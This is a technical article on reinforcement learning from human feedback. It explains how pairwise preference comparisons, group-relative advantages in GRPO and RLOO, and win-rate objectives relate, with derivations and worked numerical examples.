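# Expected Win Rate as a Training Objective: Pairwise Comparisons in Group-Based Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback

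## Preference models, policies and training on groups of responses

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods that train language models on people's judgements of their answers. Researchers developed it for goals that nobody knows how to write as a formula, and it became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. Lambert (2025) describes the standard recipe in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first train a model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences between answers and fit a second model that gives any answer a numerical score. Finally, they adjust the first model so that its answers score higher. Some methods skip the score and directly use judgements of which of two answers is better. These methods try to raise the model's expected win rate, which is the share of such comparisons that its answers are expected to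 win.

Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, give an example of comparing two answers. A student asks how to respond to a professor's email about a delayed assignment. One answer suggests a polite apology with a reason and a new deadline. The other tells the student to say they were busy, since professors have to deal with it. Most people would pick the first answer at once, but far fewer could say whether it deserves a seven or an eight out of ten, or whether an eight here means the same as an eight for an answer about tax law. Yu (2026), in *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, starts from the observation that choosing the better of two outcomes is often easier and more reliable than scoring either one, which raises the question of how far training can get on choices alone.

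### Policies, judges and labels

The *policy* is the model being trained. For a prompt x, it defines a probability distribution π(y|x) over responses y. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, so π(y|x) is a product of token probabilities, each dependent on the prompt and the previous tokens. Training changes the model's parameters θ, which moves probability from some responses to others.

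*Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) argued that the whole response should count as a single action, rather than each token as a separate decision, because the response is judged only once it is complete. In the paper's experiments, modelling partial responses was unnecessary for preference training. When the whole response is the action, the policy in effect picks one response y from a very large set of possible responses.

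A *preference model*, or judge, compares two responses to a prompt and returns a verdict on which is better. It can be a person or another language model. The *comparison label* c(y, y') is +1 if the judge prefers y, −1 if the judge prefers y', and 0 for a tie. Swapping the two responses flips the sign, so c(y', y) = −c(y, y'). Much of the later mathematics depends on this property, called *antisymmetry*.

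Two people may disagree about which response is better, and a language model may give different verdicts on two runs. For such inconsistent judges, the basic quantity is P(y beats y'), the probability that y wins. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, write antisymmetry as P(y' beats y) = 1 − P(y beats y'). If a tie counts as half a win for each side, the average label is 2P(y beats y') − 1. A response that beats another 70% of the time therefore has an average label of 0.4 in that comparison.

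A *score* is a number r(y) assigned to a response y on its own. It may come from a reward model, which is usually a language model with an extra output layer that produces a single number, or from a verifier, a program that checks the final answer to a mathematics problem or runs a piece of code. Two responses can be compared by their scores, with the higher score winning, but deriving scores from comparisons requires an assumption.

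### The Bradley–Terry model

The usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry model. Each response has a hidden score, and the chance that one response beats another depends on the gap between their scores:

P(y beats y') = σ(r(y) − r(y')), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a probability of one half, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding the same constant to every score changes none of the probabilities, as Lambert notes. Developers fit a reward model by choosing the parameters that make the recorded human choices most likely, which means minimising −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over the data.

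Zeng and colleagues derive the Bradley–Terry formula by supposing that a judge perceives each response's true score plus some random error, and picks the response with the larger total. If the errors are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution, which has a bell-like curve, the choice probabilities are exactly those the formula gives.

The assumption puts every response to a prompt on a single scale and fixes how separate comparisons must fit together. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, the score gaps add up to about 2, so the model must predict that A beats C 88% of the time. It cannot represent a cycle, in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A. Lambert calls the model a useful approximation that often works well in RLHF, which seems fair.

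*Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling* (2025) agrees that human preference data record relative judgements and do not certify any single output as correct, but it concludes that training should build the Bradley–Terry probabilities into the objective, because treating preferences as a checkable reward discards that structure. Its disagreement with methods that avoid the Bradley–Terry model is partly about data. A scale fitted to many comparisons can pool information across them, but if the scale is wrong, the error affects everything that uses the scores.

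### The policy gradient

Whatever the judge supplies, training has to turn it into a change in θ. Let f(y) be some fixed measure of how good a response is, and let the aim be to raise E[f(y)], its average over the responses that the policy writes. The gradient ∇ of this average is the direction in which to move θ. It is awkward to compute directly, because θ affects the average only through which responses come up. The way round this is an identity:

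∇E[f(y)] = E[f(y) ∇log π(y|x)].

The proof starts by writing the average as the sum over all responses of π(y|x) f(y). Only π depends on θ, so the gradient is the sum of f(y) ∇π(y|x). Because ∇log π = ∇π / π, each ∇π equals π ∇log π, which makes the sum an average of f(y) ∇log π(y|x) over the policy's responses.

The right-hand side can be estimated from samples alone. The REINFORCE method (1992) draws a response y, evaluates f(y), and raises the response's log-probability in proportion to f(y), or lowers it if f(y) is negative. Statisticians call ∇log π the score function, which is unrelated to the score of a response. The proof assumes that f stays fixed as θ changes. This is true of an ordinary reward, but the assumption needs care when f measures how often a response beats the policy's other responses, because that rate depends on θ.

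The raw method is noisy in practice, and subtracting a *baseline* b from f(y) reduces this noise. If b does not depend on y, the expected gradient stays the same. The extra term is b times the average of ∇log π(y|x). By the step used above, that average is the sum of ∇π(y|x) over all responses, which is zero because the probabilities always sum to 1. The baseline may differ from prompt to prompt, but it must not depend on the response it is applied to.

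A simple example shows how much a baseline can help. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, A and B, with f(A) = 101 and f(B) = 100. One parameter controls the log-odds of A over B, and the two are currently equally likely, so ∇log π is +½ for A and −½ for B. Without a baseline, sampling A gives an estimate of 50.5 and sampling B gives −50. Their average, 0.25, is the true gradient, but each estimate is off by about 50. With a baseline of 100.5, A gives ½ × ½ = 0.25 and B gives (−½) × (−½) = 0.25, so either sample gives the true gradient.

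A response's *advantage* is its reward minus the baseline, and this number multiplies ∇log π. A good baseline is the policy's average reward on that prompt, but this average is unknown. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm behind early RLHF, trains a second network to predict it. That network is typically about as large as the policy, so it adds considerable memory and computation.

### Training on groups

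Group-based training estimates the baseline from other responses to the same prompt. In outline, following the general algorithm that Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) set out in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*, it runs like this:

1. Take a batch of prompts and sample G responses to each from the current policy.
2. Judge the responses, so that each has a reward, r₁ to r_G.
3. Centre the rewards within each group to get the advantages A₁ to A_G.
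4. Move θ a small step along the average of A_i ∇log π(y_i|x), and start again with the new policy.

The methods differ mostly in the third step. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the advantage is the reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G).

When all the rewards in a group are equal the formula reads 0/0, and Vojnovic and Yun set the advantage to zero, so the group has no influence on the reward part of the update. The leave-one-out version, REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), does not divide by anything and compares each reward with the mean of the others:

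A_i = r_i − (1/(G − 1)) Σ_{j≠i} r_j.

For groups of four responses that a verifier marks right (1) or wrong (0), the two formulas give these advantages:

| Rewards | GRPO: right answer | GRPO: wrong answer | RLOO: right answer | RLOO: wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1.73 | −0.58 | 1.00 | −0.33 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.67 | −0.67 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | – | 0 | – |

The leave-one-out baseline does not depend on the response it is applied to, so the argument about baselines covers it exactly. The plain group mean does include r_i, but this does little harm, because subtracting it gives (G − 1)/G times the RLOO advantage, and a larger step size makes up for the difference. Zhou and colleagues also show why a group mean is a good substitute for PPO's second network. As G grows, the error of the gradient estimate approaches that of an ideal method that uses the policy's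 true average reward on each prompt.

Dividing by the standard deviation changes how much each prompt counts. In a group of 64 with a single right answer, that answer gets an advantage of 7.9 under GRPO, which divides, and 1 under RLOO, which does not. Lambert describes the choice as a trade-off, because dividing favours prompts on which nearly all the responses succeed or nearly all fail, while not dividing gives less weight to hard prompts with a rare success, which may be the most useful to learn from. With only two responses per group, dividing leaves only the sign of the difference between their rewards.

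The RLOO formula can also be written as A_i = (1/(G − 1)) Σ_{j≠i} (r_i − r_j), so the rewards enter only as differences between pairs of responses.

Most implementations add two safeguards. *Clipping* stops rewarding further change in a sampled token's probability once it has moved, in the direction its advantage favours, by more than a set fraction of its value under the policy that produced the sample. A *penalty* of strength β discourages the policy from departing from a *reference model*, typically the model before this stage of training. However, Lambert reports that many training runs for reasoning now switch off the penalty.

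### Origin and present use

Shao, Wang and colleagues introduced GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 144,000 mathematics questions, with 64 responses to each question and β = 0.04. Accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a harder set of competition problems. Those scores are long out of date, but the method is still used. The leave-one-out estimator is older than GRPO. Ahmadian and colleagues credit it to Kool and others (2019), and it beat PPO in their own tests on summarisation and dialogue.

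GRPO spread after DeepSeek used it for its reasoning model R1, and by 2026 authors in distant fields treated it as the default. *CRAFT* (2026), on models for mobile networks, calls it the "de facto" choice for reasoning-oriented training, and *Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Selective Evidence Adoption* (2026) describes it as a new mainstream paradigm. These remarks don't measure how widely GRPO is used, and the companies with the most complex models do not publish their full recipes. However, newer algorithms also suggest that its approach has become standard. In the November 2026 edition of his book, Lambert describes successors such as GSPO and CISPO, designed for very large models, which change the clipping and the probability ratios but keep the group-relative advantage.

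In most of this work, the second step still gives each response a score. Shao and colleagues remarked that comparing responses within a group suits reward models well, since these models typically learn from comparisons between answers to the same question. But their own reward model scored each response separately, and the algorithm compared the responses only afterwards, by subtracting the group's average from each score.

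## From pairwise comparisons to an objective for the policy

The policy gradient needs a number for each response, but a comparison label belongs to a pair. Averaging the labels of one response over many opponents closes the gap. Fix a prompt, and let μ be the *opponent distribution*, which supplies the response on the other side of the comparison. The *win margin* of a response y is its average label against that opponent:

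W(y) = E[c(y, y')], where y' ~ μ.

The objective is the average win margin of the responses that the policy π writes:

J(π, μ) = E[W(y)], where y ~ π.

With many prompts, J is also an average over prompts, which the formulas here leave out.

The win margin is the probability of winning minus the probability of losing. The *win rate* is the probability of winning plus half the probability of a tie. The three probabilities sum to 1, so

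P(win) − P(loss) = P(win) − (1 − P(win) − P(tie)) = 2 × (P(win) + ½P(tie)) − 1.

The margin is therefore twice the win rate, minus one, just as for the average label of a single pair. Raising the margin raises the win rate, so the choice between them affects only the step size. Yu, however, uses "win rate" for the margin, which runs from −1 to 1, so a win rate of 0.2 in that paper corresponds to an ordinary win rate of 60%.

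### Fixed, frozen and live opponents

The simplest opponent is a distribution that stays the same throughout training. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes identity preference optimisation, which aims for a high win rate against a fixed policy. *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* (2025) instead compares each sampled answer with a ground-truth answer to the same prompt. For evaluation rather than training, *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes the win rate against a reference model as a target for judging systems that write N answers and keep the highest-scoring one, and notes that this target does not require the Bradley–Terry model.

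With a fixed opponent, W(y) does not depend on the parameters θ, so it is an ordinary reward and the policy gradient applies to it unchanged. But the opponent can become too easy to beat. Once nearly every response beats it, nearly every margin is close to 1, and the labels hardly distinguish a good response from a very good one.

A *frozen copy* of the current policy avoids this, because the opponent improves along with the model. At each update, the copy supplies the opposing responses and is held constant when the gradient is computed. The updated policy then becomes the next frozen copy. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) defines its training loss this way, as the negative margin against the current policy. The copy and the policy have the same parameters at the moment of sampling, so training doesn't need a second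 network in memory, and one group of responses can serve as both players and opponents.

Nash-MD, which Calandriello and colleagues discuss, takes an intermediate approach, drawing opponents from a blend of the current policy and the reference model.

A *live* opponent is also the current policy, but the gradient includes the effect of θ on both sides of the comparison. This gives no training signal, even though a change in θ does change both sides.

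### Why the live objective has no gradient

With the same policy on both sides, the objective is

J(π, π) = Σ_y Σ_y' π(y) π(y') c(y, y').

The names y and y' are arbitrary, so exchanging them leaves the sum unchanged:

J(π, π) = Σ_y Σ_y' π(y') π(y) c(y', y).

Antisymmetry gives c(y', y) = −c(y, y'), so the second expression is the negative of the first. J(π, π) therefore equals its own negative and must be zero. If the judge is inconsistent, the same proof works with the average label in place of c.

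The proof does not depend on how good the policy is, so a model that writes excellent answers and one that writes gibberish both score zero against themselves. Since the objective is zero for every θ, its gradient is also zero everywhere.

The same fact appears in work on games. *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework* (2020) tabulates win rates between saved versions of a policy, and the entry for a version against itself is always 50%. *Best Response Shaping* (2024) proves that in a symmetric game the two sides of self-play have equal expected returns. If the game is also zero-sum, the returns sum to zero, so both are zero.

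The product rule shows where the signal goes. The gradient of J(π, π) has two parts:

∇J = Σ_y Σ_y' [∇π(y)] π(y') c(y, y') + Σ_y Σ_y' π(y) [∇π(y')] c(y, y').

The first part, g, measures how θ changes the policy as a player. The second measures how θ changes the policy as an opponent, and the same exchange of names shows that it equals −g. The two parts cancel because any improvement in the model improves its opponent equally. Freezing the copy removes the second part and leaves g.

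### Crediting each response from its own side

The same distinction decides how to use a single sampled pair. Draw y and y' from the policy and obtain the label c = c(y, y'). One could multiply the log-probability gradients of both responses by this label:

c × [∇log π(y) + ∇log π(y')].

In expectation this is g − g = 0. For any two responses A and B, the policy is equally likely to draw them in either order. If the judge prefers A, the order A, B gives both responses a credit of +1 and the order B, A gives both a credit of −1, so the updates cancel on average. Each individual update is generally not zero, so the parameters would still move, but with no tendency to improve.

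What rescues training is to credit each response from its own side. The first response gets c(y, y') = c, and the second gets c(y', y) = −c:

c × [∇log π(y) − ∇log π(y')].

Now the order of drawing makes no difference, because the winner's credit is always +1 and the loser's is always −1. The expected update is g + g = 2g, which points in the same direction as the frozen-copy gradient. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Tiapkin, Calandriello et al., 2025) uses this difference of gradients in its self-play method. One can also update only the first response and use the second purely as an opponent, as Nash-MD does. With the frozen copy as opponent, the expected update is then g, but only one of the two responses contributes a gradient.

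The opposite signs must go to different responses. In *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026) analyse a self-play design in which one generated answer plays both roles in a zero-sum game. The answer earns r in one role and −r in the other, and both rewards enter the same GRPO group. Their contributions to the gradient multiply the same ∇log π(y), so they cancel exactly in every sample and leave only the penalty for moving away from the reference model. Nie and colleagues avoided this by having the model propose strategies for both players and scoring each proposal on how close it came to an equilibrium.

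### Estimating the gradient from a group

The part of the gradient that survives freezing can also take the usual policy-gradient form:

g = E[W(y) ∇log π(y)], where y ~ π and W stays fixed.

This is the gradient of the win margin against a frozen copy, taken at the point where the policy and the copy coincide. Computing W(y) exactly would take a comparison with every response the policy might write. A lemma of Yu's shows that a small group is enough to estimate g without bias. Sample G responses independently from the current policy, and give each one its average label against the others:

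A_i = (1/(G − 1)) Σ_{j≠i} c(y_i, y_j).

To prove this, we first hold y_i fixed. The other responses are independent draws from the policy, so each label c(y_i, y_j) has expectation W(y_i), and so does their average. We then multiply this average by ∇log π(y_i), which depends only on y_i, and take the expectation over y_i. The result is E[W(y) ∇log π(y)], which is g.

The lemma holds for any group of two or more samples, and a larger group reduces the noise without changing the expected update. The labels in a group are not independent, since c(y_1, y_2) and c(y_2, y_1) come from the same comparison, but this does not affect the expected update because the expectation of a sum does not depend on whether its terms are independent. However, the samples must come from the current policy. If training reuses a batch after several updates, the average label estimates the margin against the older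 policy that generated the batch.

In code, freezing the copy only means treating the A_i as constants when taking the gradient. Swamy and colleagues do much the same for simulated control tasks, using the share of comparisons a trajectory wins as its reward.

J(π, π) is the policy's average win margin against itself, so it is zero on every prompt. The usual baseline, the policy's average reward, is therefore zero, and there is no need to subtract it.

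The average reward therefore cannot show progress. The advantages in each group sum to zero throughout training, however much the model improves. Comparing the model with its earlier versions can show progress, and *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework* uses 100 saved versions from each training run to do this. Ideally, each version beats the earlier ones and loses to the later ones.

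### An example with three responses

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. A beats B and C, and B beats C. The policy writes them with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A response ties with itself, so the margins against a frozen copy are

- W(A) = 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5
- W(B) = −0.5 + 0.2 = −0.3
- W(C) = −0.5 − 0.3 = −0.8

Their average under the policy is 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.3 × 0.3 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0, as the proof requires.

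To see what the update does, let the policy be a softmax, in which each response a has an adjustable number z_a, its *logit*, and π(a) is proportional to e^(z_a). The derivative of log π(b) with respect to z_a is 1 − π(a) if b is a, and −π(a) otherwise. Averaging W(b) times this derivative over b gives

expected push on z_a = π(a) × (W(a) − average of W) = π(a) W(a),

where the last step uses the fact that the average is zero. The table gives these pushes, and the position after one expected update with step size 1.

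| Response | Probability | Win margin | Push on logit | New probability | New win margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| B | 0.30 | −0.30 | −0.09 | 0.25 | −0.43 |
| C | 0.20 | −0.80 | −0.16 | 0.16 | −0.84 |

The new policy has a margin of about 0.09 against the old one, which corresponds to a win rate of nearly 55%. Its margin against itself is again zero. The judge's verdicts have not changed, but all three responses now have lower margins because each is compared with A more often.

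B has a negative margin here even though it beats C, because the policy already writes A half the time. If the policy wrote A, B and C with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, B's margin would be −0.1 + 0.6 = 0.5 and the update would raise its logit. A response's win margin depends on what the policy currently writes, so the margins change as updates change the policy. This does not establish whether repeated updates converge to a minimax winner, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time.

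### Is win rate the only sensible objective?

Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, argue that preference data leave almost no alternative to the win margin as a training objective. They consider any rule that scores a model with a single number, given a distribution of prompts, a judge and an opponent distribution. They call such a rule *grounded* if it meets two conditions.

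1. *Preference-consistency.* Suppose there is one prompt, the model always writes y and the opponent always writes y'. The model's value must then be h(P(y beats y')), where h is some strictly increasing function. A response that wins more often must get a higher value.
2. *Prevalence-consistency.* Suppose a model behaves like one model a fraction a of the time and like another the rest of the time. Its value must then be a times the value of the first plus (1 − a) times the value of the second. The same must hold for mixtures of prompts and mixtures of opponents.

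Their theorem is that a rule is grounded if and only if it has the form

E[h(P(y beats y'))],

averaged over prompts, the model's responses and the opponent's responses. They call this the *h-win rate*. Taking h(p) = p gives the ordinary win rate, and h(p) = 2p − 1 gives the win margin.

The proof uses the fact that any distribution over a finite set of responses is a mixture of cases in which one response is certain. By the second condition, a model's value is a weighted average over such cases, for prompts, responses and opponents. The first condition gives the value of each case. Conversely, an expectation is linear in the probabilities, so every h-win rate meets both conditions.

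The theorem rules out some common measures, such as accuracy on a fixed set of recorded pairs, which is the share of pairs in which a model gives the better response the higher probability. Suppose the recorded pairs contain only A and B, and a third response, C, is far worse than both. A model can rank A above B and still write C most of the time, so it can have perfect accuracy and a very low win rate. Zhang and Ranganath use an example like this to criticise direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method that trains on recorded pairs. DPO's loss can improve while the model's win rate falls.

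#### The choice of opponent

Zhang and Ranganath let the user choose the opponent, and the choice can matter a great deal. In the three-response example, an opponent that always writes C gives A and B the same margin of 1, so the objective does not favor A over B. An opponent that always writes B gives A, B and C margins of 1, 0 and −1, which separates all three.

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found a similar effect in practice. They studied AlpacaEval, a benchmark that ranks language models by their win rate against one baseline model, and compared 20 models with one another. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, the ranking depended on the baseline. Using Llama-3-70B and Claude-3-Opus as baselines, for example, gave inconsistent rankings. The judge's average verdicts contained no cycles between models, so the baseline can matter even when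 preferences are fairly orderly. The study concerns evaluation and its judges are now old, but training against a fixed opponent raises the same problem.

Using a frozen copy of the policy as the opponent avoids an arbitrary choice of opponent, but the standard then changes whenever the copy does. At each update, the theorem applies only to the win rate against the current copy, so it does not provide a single scale for the whole run. Always using the model itself as the opponent would not provide one either, because every model would have a win rate of 50%.

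#### The choice of h

The user also chooses the function h, and different choices can reverse a ranking. Suppose the opponent writes two responses equally often. Response Y beats each of them 60% of the time, while Z beats one 95% of the time and the other 20%. Y has the higher win rate, at 60% against 57.5%. But if h is the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), Y gets 0.41 and Z gets 0.78, because the log-odds rise steeply as p approaches 1. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this h turns the win rate into the average difference in hidden scores, which standard RLHF maximises. Zhang and Ranganath show that all choices of h share the same best policies when that model holds, so a disagreement like the one over Y and Z can arise only when preferences do not fit the model.

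Training on bare verdicts largely limits the objective to the ordinary win rate. If there are no ties, a label takes only two values, so any function of it is the same label rescaled and shifted, and its average is the win rate rescaled and shifted in the same way. Any other h requires an estimate of the probability P(y beats y') itself, either from a judge that reports one or from repeated verdicts on the same pair.

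Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025) also give a theoretical reason to restrict h. In *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, they ask which transformations give good results when two policies play against each other to equilibrium. One of their criteria is that the solution always stays within the Smith set, the smallest group of responses in which every member beats every response outside the group. They prove that, for continuous transformations and no ties, this holds only if h(p) + h(1 − p) is the same for every p. Win rate and log-odds satisfy this condition, but the plain logarithm does not. The condition is the same symmetry that made the live objective constant. Zhang and Ranganath put less weight on this symmetry because they see no reason why learning from preferences should be a constant-sum game.

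#### Does linearity beg the question?

The second condition comes close to assuming the conclusion, because a rule that is linear in mixtures over a finite set of responses is already an average. The first condition only determines what is averaged.

The average quality of a model's worst tenth of responses depends on exactly how often the model writes each response, yet it is not linear. Zhang and Ranganath's defense of linearity, that any other rule weights responses differently from how often the model writes them, is therefore too quick. Someone worried about rare disasters might reasonably prefer the worst-tenth average, because they have little effect on win rate. If a model with a 60% win rate has 1% of its responses replaced by an answer that loses every comparison, its win rate drops only to 59.4%. Linearity also excludes any credit for variety. If two models each write a single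 poem and each wins 60% of the time, a mixture of the two also wins 60% of the time, although users might like having both poems.

The better argument for linearity is practical. Training can estimate an average over responses one sample at a time, which the policy gradient depends on. The theorem also concerns which objective to aim for, not how easy it is to optimise. In Zhang and Ranganath's own experiments, methods that optimised win rate directly often did worse than the theory led them to expect.

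## Groups of two responses

Vojnovic and Yun point out that with groups of two responses, GRPO reduces scores to the same information that a preference model gives. To see why, let r₁ and r₂ be the two rewards, and let d = r₁ − r₂ be the gap between them.

1. The mean is (r₁ + r₂)/2.
2. Subtracting the mean leaves d/2 for the first response and −d/2 for the second.
3. The standard deviation is the square root of the average squared deviation, √(½ × (d²/4 + d²/4)) = |d|/2.
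4. Dividing gives A₁ = (d/2) / (|d|/2) = sign(d) and A₂ = −sign(d).

The better response gets an advantage of +1 and the worse one gets −1, regardless of the gap between their rewards. Rewards of 9 and 2 produce the same update as rewards of 7.01 and 7.00. If the rewards are equal, both advantages are zero by convention.

Vojnovic and Yun then average the advantage over responses y from the policy being updated and y' from the policy before the update. The result is the win margin, P(y beats y') − P(y' beats y), where "beats" means having the higher reward. A developer who runs GRPO with a reward model and groups of two is therefore training for win rate, perhaps unintentionally.

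### Variants of the normalisation

Software often departs slightly from this formula. The standard GRPO function in verl, an open-source training library, uses the sample standard deviation, which divides the sum of squares by G − 1 instead of G. For a pair, this standard deviation is |d|/√2, so the advantages are ±0.707. The direction of the update is the same, but any penalty for diverging from the reference model has about 1.4 times as much weight relative to the reward.

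The function also adds a small constant ε to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. With the original standard deviation, the advantage then becomes

(d/2) / (|d|/2 + ε) = d / (|d| + 2ε).

A tie now gives an advantage of zero without a special rule. The default ε in verl is one millionth, so even a gap of 0.001 gives about 0.998 of the full advantage.

Developers can also drop the division. Subtracting only the group mean leaves ±d/2, and RLOO gives the plain difference, ±d. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* describes a setting that turns the division off and warns that the size of the updates then depends directly on the scale of the rewards.

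| Method | Better response, gap 0.02 | Better response, gap 7 | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| GRPO, sample standard deviation | 0.707 | 0.707 | 0 |
| GRPO, ε = 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.997 | 0 |
| Group mean only | 0.01 | 3.5 | 0 |
| RLOO | 0.02 | 7 | 0 |

Without the division, training optimizes the average reward instead of the win rate, and the two can rank options differently when rewards are random. In one of Yu's examples, one option always earns 0, while the other earns 1 with probability 0.9 and −20 otherwise. The second option wins 90% of comparisons but has an average reward of −1.1. In Yu's simulations, GRPO with the division chose the option with the lower average in all 20 runs, and only the version without the division chose the option with the higher average. Which choice is better depends on whether the −20 represents a real loss or is an arbitrary number from a reward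 model.

### Verdicts and probabilities

A preference model supplies the sign directly. If it outputs c = c(y₁, y₂) for the pair, the average-label formula for a group of two gives A₁ = c and A₂ = −c, which are the advantages GRPO would compute from any scores that ranked the two responses the same way. The preference model can therefore replace the reward model without any other change to the algorithm. Normalised GRPO also gives the same advantages whether a win and a loss are coded as 1 and 0 or as 1 and −1.

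However, if the preference model reports a probability, using the two responses' probabilities as rewards in GRPO exaggerates weak preferences. Suppose the model gives the first response a 51% chance of being better, so the rewards are 0.51 and 0.49. Normalisation turns any gap between two rewards into +1 and −1, so this gap of 0.02 counts as a full win. The average label for this pair is only 2 × 0.51 − 1 = 0.02.

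Two simple methods avoid the problem. One draws a label at random, +1 with probability P and −1 with probability 1 − P, where P is the reported probability. The other uses 2P − 1 as the advantage of the first response and 1 − 2P as that of the second, with no normalisation. Both methods give the correct average, and the second method adds no randomness. Normalising the probabilities replaces 2P − 1 with the sign of P − ½.

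This substitution can reverse the direction of an update. Suppose a response faces three equally common opponents, beating two of them 51% of the time and the third 5% of the time. Its average win margin is (0.02 + 0.02 − 0.90)/3 = −0.29, so training should make it less likely. But the signs average (1 + 1 − 1)/3 = 0.33, so training makes it more likely. Using signs also breaks the first of Zhang and Ranganath's two conditions, because winning 99% of the time counts no more than winning 51% of the time.

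*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) reports a similar effect in experiments on a related task, predicting the probability of chance outcomes. GRPO made models extremely overconfident, while PPO, RLOO and GRPO without the division left them well calibrated. To see how this can happen with a pair, suppose an event occurs 60% of the time, one response predicts 60% and the other 99%, and the reward is the negative squared error. The 99% prediction is closer whenever the event occurs, so it wins 60% of the comparisons and the signs favour it. Yet its average squared error is 0.39, against 0.24 for the accurate prediction, so the plain differences would favour the accurate one.

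### The update for one pair

Averaging the advantage times the log-probability gradient over the two responses gives

½c × [∇log π(y₁) − ∇log π(y₂)].

The previous section showed that the same expression without the ½ has expectation 2g, so this one has expectation g, the frozen-copy gradient.

In the earlier example, A, B and C have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the pair drawn is A and B, the update raises A's logit by ½, lowers B's by ½ and leaves C's unchanged. A and B are drawn together with probability 2 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.3, and A and C with probability 0.2. The expected change in A's logit is therefore ½ × (0.3 + 0.2) = 0.25, as in the earlier table.

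DPO's gradient contains the same difference. For a recorded pair with winner y⁺ and loser y⁻, DPO minimises −log σ(m), where

m = β [log(π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻))].

Here π_ref is the reference model, and m measures how much more strongly the policy favours the winner than the reference model does. A step down the gradient of this loss moves the parameters along

β σ(−m) × [∇log π(y⁺) − ∇log π(y⁻)].

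DPO's gradient has the same direction as GRPO's for a pair, but its weight depends on m. The weight is 0.5β when training starts from the reference model (m = 0), and falls to 0.12β at m = 2 and 0.02β at m = 4. If the policy has moved the wrong way, to m = −2, the weight is 0.88β. DPO therefore gives more weight to pairs that the policy does not yet separate, while GRPO gives every untied pair a weight of ½.

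GRPO's updates can also fade as the policy learns, but here the reason is that the policy draws both responses in a pair less often. The chance of drawing a given pair is 2π(y⁺)π(y⁻), so a policy that produces one response 99% of the time and the other 1% draws both in only about 2% of pairs. DPO uses every recorded pair on each pass through its data.

The difference matters when the judge is inconsistent. Suppose it prefers A to B in 73% of verdicts. DPO's average push towards A is proportional to

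0.73 σ(−m) − 0.27 σ(m) = 0.73 − σ(m),

which reaches zero at m = 1. Beyond that point, DPO pushes back towards B. The GRPO pair has an average label of 0.46 in favour of A whatever the policy's current probabilities, so without a penalty it keeps moving probability from B to A. DPO fits the judge's probabilities, whereas GRPO with pairs tries to win as often as possible.

### Right-or-wrong rewards

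Replacing the difference between two rewards with its sign loses nothing when a verifier marks each response 1 or 0, because the difference is already −1, 0 or 1. Let p be the policy's success rate on a prompt. A right answer gets +1 if the other response is wrong and 0 otherwise, so its expected advantage is 1 − p. Similarly, a wrong answer's is −p. Both equal the reward minus the ideal baseline, p, so the expected update is ∇p.

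A pair contributes only when one response is right and the other wrong, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p), at most one half. Larger groups also contribute nothing when their responses are all right or all wrong. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, estimate from recorded solve rates on 215,608 mathematics problems that this would happen in 44% of groups of eight.

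Larger groups also change the objective. As the group grows, its mean approaches p and its standard deviation approaches √(p(1 − p)), so the expected update approaches

∇p / √(p(1 − p)).

This is the gradient of 2·arcsin(√p), whose derivative with respect to p is 1/√(p(1 − p)). Davis and Recht (2025) derive the same objective in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* for an idealised GRPO that knows the true mean and variance. The table shows how strongly this objective favours very easy and very hard prompts.

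| Success rate p | Weight on ∇p, pairs | Weight on ∇p, very large groups | Chance that a pair is informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 | 2.0 | 50% |
| 0.10 | 1 | 3.3 | 18% |
| 0.01 | 1 | 10.1 | 2% |

Davis and Recht also give a formula for finite groups. For two responses and a stabilising constant ε, it simplifies to p/(1 + 2ε), which is the success rate divided by a constant. Groups of three also give the success rate up to a constant factor, because one and two right answers out of three have the same standard deviation, so the division is by a constant. The extra weight on hard and easy prompts begins with groups of four.

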